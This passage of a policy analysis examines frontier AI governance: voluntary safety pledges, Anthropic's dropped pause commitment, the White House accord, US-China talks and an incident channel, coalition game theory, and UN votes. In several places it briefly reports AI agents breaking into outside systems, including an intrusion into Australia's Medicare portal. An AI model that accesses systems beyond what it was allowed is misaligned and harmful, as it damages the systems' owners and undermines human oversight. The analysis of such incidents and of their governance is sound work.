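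Exclusion from a market can deter more than a fine. Suppose a fifth of the developer's revenue, $4 billion, comes from Europe, and serving those customers costs $1.6 billion. The developer pays to train its models whether or not it sells them there, so a year's exclusion would cost it $2.4 billion, four times the fine. If the loss is instead calculated from an average profit margin of 10 per cent, which spreads the training costs over every market, it is only $400 million a year, but even that would exceed the fine after 18 months. Exclusion is also harder to budget for than a fine with a known ceiling, because customers who have found another supplier may never return.

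A developer may doubt a government's threat to ban its model, because a ban would also take the model away from the country's own hospitals and businesses. If a small country that provided half a per cent of this developer's revenue did impose a ban, the developer would lose at most $100 million a year.

The last row of the table shows why a company might ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. When every rival must wait too, nobody gains customers from another's delay, and the developer ends up $100 million better off than if everyone had released at once. If the developer expected its share of any damage to be $4 billion instead of $10 billion, it would oppose the rule, because the extra month would save it $80 million and cost it $100 million.

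### What developers have promised since 2024

Developers face no penalty for breaking most of the commitments they have made so far. In May 2024, leading companies accepted a set of voluntary pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each agreed to publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Details of the thresholds were due before the Paris summit of February 2025.

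By December 2025, ten months after that deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Six had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

In a more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each developer's overall score, out of 4.3, alongside its record on three voluntary schemes.

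| Developer | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | OECD report | EU code of practice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Submitted | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Submitted | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Submitted | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | Published | None | Declined | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | Not published | None | No public stance | 0.88 |
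| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not published | None | No public stance | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | Published | None | Safety and security chapter only | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not published | None | No public stance | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Not published | None | Signed | 0.33 |

More developers take part when a scheme brings a legal benefit, although nine companies are too few to settle the point. Signing the EU's code gives a company a convenient way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and five of the nine signed at least part of it. Answering the OECD's questions about risk management brings no such benefit, and only three did so. Meta, xAI and Mistral submitted no answers, although all three are based in G7 countries. Five developers published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so some of this voluntary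 conduct may be preparation for binding law.

Companies have kept their promises to hold back dangerous models less well than their promises to publish. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer noted that every developer's framework now lets the developer apply it less strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. The frameworks also rarely state their thresholds in numbers, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has crossed one.

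OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to report incidents to any outside body. The Medicare break-in happened two weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and OpenAI did not disclose it for 30 days after discovering it.

The scores are less reliable than the record of who signed what. The institute's indicators include endorsement of its own call for a ban on superintelligence, and it gives companies credit for answering its survey. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute could not independently check the companies' claims. Mistral came last and did not answer the survey. It releases its models openly and objected that the method does not suit its approach to developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

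### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat drew the most criticism. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

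Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a *TIME* report. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. The board approved the change unanimously.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on all frontier developers, so a company that stops alone falls behind while the others carry on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Futurism). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

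Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which said that developers would delay if they needed to, and found it strange to read into this an unstated exception for cases where other companies did not delay.

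One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

Kaplan's claim is too strong, because a developer that stops removes the danger its next model would pose, which helps whoever that model would have harmed. Anthropic argues more persuasively that a careful company that falls behind leaves the frontier to less careful ones, but any developer that considers itself the careful one can say the same.

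The new condition has another weakness, because two companies cannot both hold a significant lead. If every developer adopted it, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. Developers could instead promise to pause whenever certain named rivals also pause. They could all keep this promise at the same time, but each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

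### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company is to set up internal controls on its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team is to check the controls, and an independent outside auditor is to check them again. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

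The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's. Its four layers of control also don't include a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back, which the Seoul commitments had at least on paper.

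Outside audits would still be an improvement. In June 2026 the institute's reviewers found that almost no developer had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and that some outside testers were paid by the developer they were testing. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. Until then, American consumer-protection law might give the accord a little force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But it would be hard to prove that a company had deceived anyone if it had said only what developers "should" do.

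### Do firms want rules that bind their rivals?

If competition prevents a careful company from stopping, that company should want a rule that stops everyone. Many leaders of AI companies say they do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help to work out the details. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

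The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An outside evaluator need not delay a release, so this was also the step least likely to drive away either company's customers.

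Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who share safety research directly with each other risk breaching American antitrust law, and that they need a third-party intermediary. An agreement among competitors to slow their products down would presumably carry a greater risk, so companies that wanted one would have a good reason to ask governments for it.

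Altman and Amodei presented proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei went further, calling for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also proposed global testing standards and notification of serious incidents. Neither man's proposals, as Xinhua reports them, included penalties for developers or a body that could order a developer to stop.

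Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depended on several well-funded companies in both the United States and China stopping at the same time, on the same verifiable terms. The companies did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

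One would expect these conditions from a developer in the last row of the worked example, which gains from a delay only if its rivals wait too. They would also suit a developer that never wants to pause and expects nobody to meet them. Since the offer alone does not show which kind of company is making it, it helps to look at what the companies have done that put them at some disadvantage.

Some firms did pause training without a common rule after their agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's pause came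 six months after it had dropped its pledge, so dropping the pledge did not rule out pausing alone.

The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument from competition, in which competitive pressure prevents any company from stopping. But they still fit the worked example, because after a public break-in customers, courts and legislators watch the company more closely, which raises the share of future damage it can expect to bear. The companies were reacting to incidents for which the public already blamed them, so the pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop to prevent a first incident.

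Lobbying is another costly signal, and the companies differ sharply in what they have supported. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards and endorsed both California's frontier AI law and a similar bill in Illinois. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, but in 2024 it had opposed a stricter Californian bill, partly because of the bill's provisions on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two years later, Altman recommended incident reporting to the Security Council. OpenAI had argued that the Californian bill would put American companies at a disadvantage, which is at least consistent with wanting rules that also bind foreign rivals.

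OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised over $125 million. It opposes mandatory safety testing before release and new liability for developers. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates who favour a national framework for AI. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. When Brockman signed the White House accord for the company, he accepted voluntary outside checks of the kind his group opposes making mandatory. Google and Meta both opposed the stricter Californian bill, and a trade association they belong to opposed the Illinois bill.

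In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta argued for federal rules in place of differing state laws. This fits the common-rules thesis, since a single national law would treat American rivals alike. But if Congress overrode the states before agreeing on a national law, the companies would have no rules to follow. OpenAI has since moved closer to the thesis by calling for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters.

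Chesterman suggests in Just Security that large companies call for regulation partly in the hope that it will strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, makes the same accusation against companies that warn of existential risk. This is plausible because a reporting system that costs $50 million a year would take 0.25 per cent of a developer's revenue if it earned $20 billion, but 10 per cent if it earned $500 million. Such a requirement may still be a good one, but a large developer's support for it is weak evidence that the developer would accept a rule that delayed its own best model.

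A company that dislikes a rule can threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still under negotiation, but he took the remark back within days. Companies may not need to make the threat, because most states, as Chesterman observes, worry more about regulating too much than too little, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. A frontier developer would find it hard to leave the United States, however, since it cannot move its data centres and may need an American licence for new chips abroad. Leaving a foreign market is easier, so the threat should worry the EU or Australia more than the United States.

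Governments also depend on the companies' expertise to understand what they are regulating, partly because the companies have so much money to spend on research. Chesterman notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI now go into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier.

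Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Their joint association said in February 2026 that they had used the agreement, but did not say which companies had shared what. In China, DeepSeek helped to draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped to draft a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. A government that cannot judge a model for itself has to rely on such help, and the companies can steer it towards rules they already meet.

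The claim that firms want common rules is therefore true only of some firms and some rules. Anthropic's lobbying is more consistent with its speeches than its rivals' lobbying is with theirs, although Anthropic too has weakened its unilateral commitments. Firms most widely support testing standards and incident reporting, which a leading developer can adopt without losing much business. Developers would lose far more business under a binding power to delay releases, and they have offered to accept delay only on conditions that no single government can meet.

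### Private certification

Ball proposes a way to reward a careful developer without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A government would authorise private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would certify companies rather than individual models, since developers now change their models almost every week.

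The reward for complying has to make up for lost business. In the worked example, a developer that waits alone ends up $700 million worse off than one that releases at once. It would accept a certifier that demanded the extra month only if immunity were worth at least that much, which would be true only if courts otherwise awarded large damages for misuse. Where courts seldom do so, a developer gives up little by staying outside the scheme.

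Competing certifiers could also lower their standards to win clients. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against this. It would also be stricter than the White House accord because the government would oversee the certifiers, whereas under the accord nobody has to authorise the auditors.

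Immunity under American law would not bind courts elsewhere, so a developer could still face claims abroad. Foreign victims who needed an American court to collect from the company might lose their claim because of a certificate their own government had no say in. They would keep their claims over a break-in by the developer's own agent, like the one in Australia, because Ball's proposed immunity covers only misuse by customers.

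## What the small number of key actors changes

The United States and China have legal authority over nearly all the companies that build frontier AI, so an agreement between them would reach almost every leading developer. A climate treaty has to change what power stations, farmers and drivers do in almost every country. Having so few key actors helps in several ways, but agreement on AI may not be easier than agreement on climate, because either government can prevent it and the two are rivals.

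### Why small groups cooperate more easily

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it largely because their group is too big. If one of a thousand members pays for something that benefits them all, he gets about a thousandth of the benefit, and nobody notices if he stops. In a group of three or four, one member's share may be large enough to justify paying for everything alone. If not, the others will at least see who has stopped contributing and can stop too.

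Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by acting alone. A host state may gain this way when the danger is a catastrophe. Olson also expected large members to bear more than their share of the burden, because small ones can count on them to act anyway. In frontier AI, the United States and China would bear the burden of restraint, and a country like Peru would still benefit from the added safety.

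Having fewer parties also makes bargaining simpler. Two parties have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among all the members was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. Two governments can also trade concessions across subjects, such as chips for minerals, without needing anyone else's consent.

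Having few key actors also simplifies monitoring. The two countries have most of the known computing power, so each mainly needs to watch the other, although counting data centres is easier than finding out what their owners run in them.

### A coalition of three among ten

In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett developed a model of environmental treaties that became the basic model of voluntary agreements between states. Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to contribute to a common good, in this case restraint in developing AI. A state that contributes loses 5, and every state, including the contributor, gains 2. No state contributes alone, because it would end up 3 worse off. States that join a coalition decide together whether contributing would make them better off.

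| Members contributing | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 18 |

The only stable coalition has three members. If one left, the other two would each get −1 if they kept contributing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider has no reason to join, since it gets 6 while three others contribute and would get only 3 as the fourth member. Larger coalitions shrink because a member can leave and still benefit from the contributions of the others, who would still find it worth continuing.

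All ten states would be better off if everyone contributed, with a net gain of 15 each. The coalition of three produces a total net gain of 45 out of a possible 150. Any three states could form it, but every state would rather be one of the seven that stay out, so the coalition may take a long time to form.

In this model, the stable number of members is the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it brings each state, rounded up. Here that is 5 divided by 2, which rounds up to 3. Large coalitions are therefore stable only when they achieve little. If each contribution gave every state 0.6 instead of 2, nine of the ten states would contribute, but all ten together would gain only 9, and full cooperation would gain them only 10.

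The result depends on the members being willing to stop. If a state expected the other two to carry on out of principle, it would get 4 by leaving and only 1 by staying.

### The same model with two large states

A few states matter more than the others in frontier AI. Suppose that two of the ten states are large, and that restraint by either one gives every state a benefit of 9, while restraint by the other eight combined would add only 2. The outcome then depends on how much each large state would give up by restraining itself.

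| Cost to each large state | It gets, restraining alone | It gets, if both restrain | What the two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 11 | Each restrains, whatever the other does |
| 12 | −3 | 6 | Both restrain if each expects the other to |
| 22.5 | −13.5 | −4.5 | Neither restrains unless others pay |

At a cost of 7, both states are in Olson's privileged position and need no treaty. At a cost of 12 they do need one, and the two of them then supply nine-tenths of the available benefit without any other state signing. Neither gains by leaving, because the other would then stop too and both would get 0. People who find the small number of actors encouraging usually have something like this case in mind.

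The last figure keeps the original ratio of 2.5 between cost and benefit. If the cost of restraint rises in proportion to what a state gives up, concentration makes agreement harder. The two large states bear almost all of the cost and receive only a fifth of the benefit. The other eight would gain 18 each, or 144 together, and a payment of a little over 9 would persuade the two to restrain. But the eight would have as much trouble sharing that payment as the nine bystanders in the earlier example.

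Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the losses from restraint include whatever a government thinks it would lose by giving up a lead. The coalition model also leaves out the fear of falling behind a rival, which drove the two-state race described earlier.

### Two vetoes and no substitutes

If the United States or China refuses to join an agreement on frontier AI, no third state's restraint can make up for it. Among ten equal states, one refusal would hardly matter because another state could take its place. Suppose each state has a 50 per cent chance of wanting an agreement, independently of the others. An agreement that needs two particular states then has a 25 per cent chance, whereas one that needs any three out of ten has about a 95 per cent chance. Real governments do not decide independently, and the United States and China might each become more willing if the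 other were. The example still shows that an agreement is much less likely when no other state can replace one that refuses.

Rivalry is also sharper between two states than among many. The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains damages cooperation most when there are only two states, and that it quickly matters less as their number rises. Suppose an agreement would bring the United States 5 and China 7, and each government cares only about how it compares with others. If there are only two states, the United States ends up 2 behind and refuses. If there are ten equal states, it compares itself with the average of the other nine, which China's gain raises by less than 1, so the United States ends up more than 4 ahead and signs.

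American officials compare themselves mainly with China. President Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the distance between the two countries makes matters worse. In remarks reported by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

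Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is more hopeful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he suggests that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more room to approve discussions with Beijing. Both views may be right, since a country that feels secure in its lead can be more open to talks even when its rival, believing it has nearly caught up, has less reason to accept limits.

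Two rivals can nevertheless reach binding agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. But they could watch each other's missile sites by satellite, and neither expected a private company to make the weapons obsolete within a year.

### How long there will be only two

There are few key actors because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. Running a finished model takes far less, and once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards.

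Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and comes from a general index of test results, so the lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be quite different. But the exact lag does not matter much for negotiators. If talks took two years and the lag were three months, anyone could run the equivalent of the models under discussion at the start for the last 21 months of the talks. Even if the lag were a year, they could do so for the last 12 months.

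Models behind the frontier can already cause trouble. Anthropic argued in June that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Khaleej Times reports claims by American security companies that Kimi models had found ways to get online when they shouldn't have, or that users could trick them into giving recipes for biological weapons. These companies sell protection against these risks, so their claims need independent confirmation. Chan, who sells no such product, also thinks some Chinese models are capable enough to cause "some real trouble".

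Most of the leading publishers of model weights are Chinese or American companies, though Mistral, in France, is the best-known exception. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore set conditions for publication as well as for training, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

The cost of training will also fall. Suppose that better methods and chips cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $37 million in three years, which many governments and a fair number of companies could afford. Each new frontier model may still cost billions, so a two-state agreement could govern the next generation of models for quite some time, but it could keep any particular capability from others for only a short period.

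### The narrow route: Washington and Beijing

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. Each government published its own account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's account, and The Straits Times quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's.

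| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | Bilateral, for "SI" incidents | Bilateral, for AI incidents |

The texts match closely, except that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept using "AI".

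Both governments left the difficult questions open. The White House did not define an incident. Public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described his plans in November. He wanted prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, and an exchange of good practice on testing models before release. He gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

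The channel's usefulness will depend on the definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal hit an American or Chinese server, it would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

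A government can also report only what it knows. Triolo thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI was slow to notice and disclose the Medicare intrusion. Until the company disclosed it, an American official with a direct line to the victim would have had nothing to pass on. Chinese companies may be no more forthcoming. Chan told Agence France-Presse that they were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October 2026, when researchers reported that a fleet of agents linked to Tencent had sought information from a map app, the company acknowledged some unintended web browsing. It attributed the activity to evaluations of other developers' models and denied deliberate targeting.

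The best argument for the channel is that it could help prevent misunderstandings. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents into the other's sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Both governments gain from avoiding a war over an accident, and neither has to slow its developers down to do so. The channel therefore requires much less cooperation than the restraint in the coalition model, which probably explains why the two could agree on it.

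Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which left out the incident channel. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

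Bessent announced a more substantial result on television the next day. He first described an agreement that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and then one that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second is narrower, because it would let a general order an attack and leave an AI system to choose every target. The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, so outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, if either. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, both governments put it in writing.

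The summit ended before the dialogue's next round, which had still not taken place as of 25 November. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November, and named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first round in September. In an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from notification towards restraint. American and Chinese officials also met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular dialogue followed, which is a reason for caution.

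The newspaper adds that the same officials are preparing the AI talks within the two countries' trade negotiations. This gives the dialogue senior leadership but exposes it to disputes over other issues. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tension rises, provided each side can protect sensitive information, but it is unclear whether officials would keep answering it during a trade war.

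McGuire suspects that September's limited results are close to the most the relationship allows. Chan thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither considers the talks useless, and McGuire thinks they could build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

### The broad route: a call and a vote

Two days before Xi's visit began, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

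The leaders asked for far more than Trump and Xi agreed to. Besides mandatory testing, they want developers to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise. The international institution they asked UN members to explore would also convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. The leaders did not specify the thresholds, and nobody who signed took on a legal duty.

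Most of the signatories correspond to the eight small states in the coalition model. They would gain a lot from restraint but can supply little of it. Von der Leyen is a partial exception, since her Commission can enforce conditions on models sold in a large market. The missing British signature is awkward because any new institution would want to draw on the experience Britain's AI Security Institute has in testing frontier models.

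A government that has not signed may still care about the issue. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. At the briefing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In the General Assembly, 128 of 194 statements that session mentioned AI, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

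Despite this interest, states were divided when they had to vote on a text. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and ten members not voting. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and it covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even if the full Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not give anyone power over AI developers or require states to take any action on their own developers.

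The objectors gave different reasons:

- The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

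Some of the governments most in favour of an international institution therefore opposed the draft. Støre had launched the leaders' call, and Norway voted against the Russian text two months later. Australia and Canada, whose prime ministers had also signed the call, objected too. These governments may still have wanted an institution, since a government can support inspections of frontier developers and dislike a resolution about development policy, especially one written by Russia. But if states that agree on the aim can't agree on a non-binding text, they will find it much harder to agree on one that provides for inspectors.

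The vote is limited evidence of opinion about AI. The committee decided twelve of its thirteen resolutions that session by recorded vote, including one on sand and dust storms that the United States opposed because it referred to meetings in Tehran. That resolution passed by 179 votes to three, however, and the AI draft was much more divisive. The resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue had passed without a vote only 15 months earlier.

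### Who is left out

In its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI compared states' participation in seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Only the G7 members had taken part in all seven, while 118 states, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none. Those 118 states make up 61 per cent of the UN's members.

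One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could have taken part in all of them. The 118 countries that took part in none are better evidence of exclusion, because joining just one initiative would have kept a country out of that group. But counting participation does not measure influence, since China took part in far fewer initiatives than Italy and its consent would matter much more to any agreement on frontier AI.

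The US–China dialogue leaves out 191 UN members, a wider gap than any of the seven. Those states could still benefit, because servers in Canberra and Nairobi would be safer if the two governments made their developers contain AI agents properly. But the incident channel, as announced, connects only Washington and Beijing. If an American agent broke into an Australian government server again, the channel would give Australia no right to be told.

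A seat at the UN also doesn't guarantee a real part in decisions. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. A ministry may have the right to attend a meeting in New York but be unable to pay for the flight or spare its only AI specialist. Cuba argued that developing countries should also have a meaningful role in creating the technology and setting its rules.

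Groups within states can be left out as well. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and its partners launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Stokel-Walker reports that its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. The American and Chinese governments are also absent. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, objected that civil society organisations are often the first to hear from people AI has harmed. The commission cannot make rules, so its membership matters less than a regulator's would, but a future regulator could easily start from the same list of members.

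### Legitimacy against speed

In 2026 the small group was quick mainly in making announcements, although speed is usually considered its advantage over a large group, which can act with everyone's authority. Trump and Xi agreed on their channel during a three-day visit, but two months later neither government had publicly explained what it would report. The UN's scientific panel, whose creation required the agreement of the whole Assembly, published its preliminary report in less than a year. The panel's task was easier, because it had to study existing research rather than obtain secrets from two rival governments.

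Acting quickly matters most where only two states have to act. A UN vote cannot make an American or Chinese developer hold back a model, but the developer's own government can do so with a letter. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, told the Geneva summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If measures aimed at frontier AI had to wait for 193 signatures, the states with the least influence over its development could delay action by the United States and China.

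Legitimacy becomes more useful as the capability spreads. Once dozens of countries can run or train a dangerous model, the United States and China will need those countries' governments to control it, and those governments may resent rules they had no part in writing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, and over the following months other states obtained changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. India considered it discriminatory and refused to join, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

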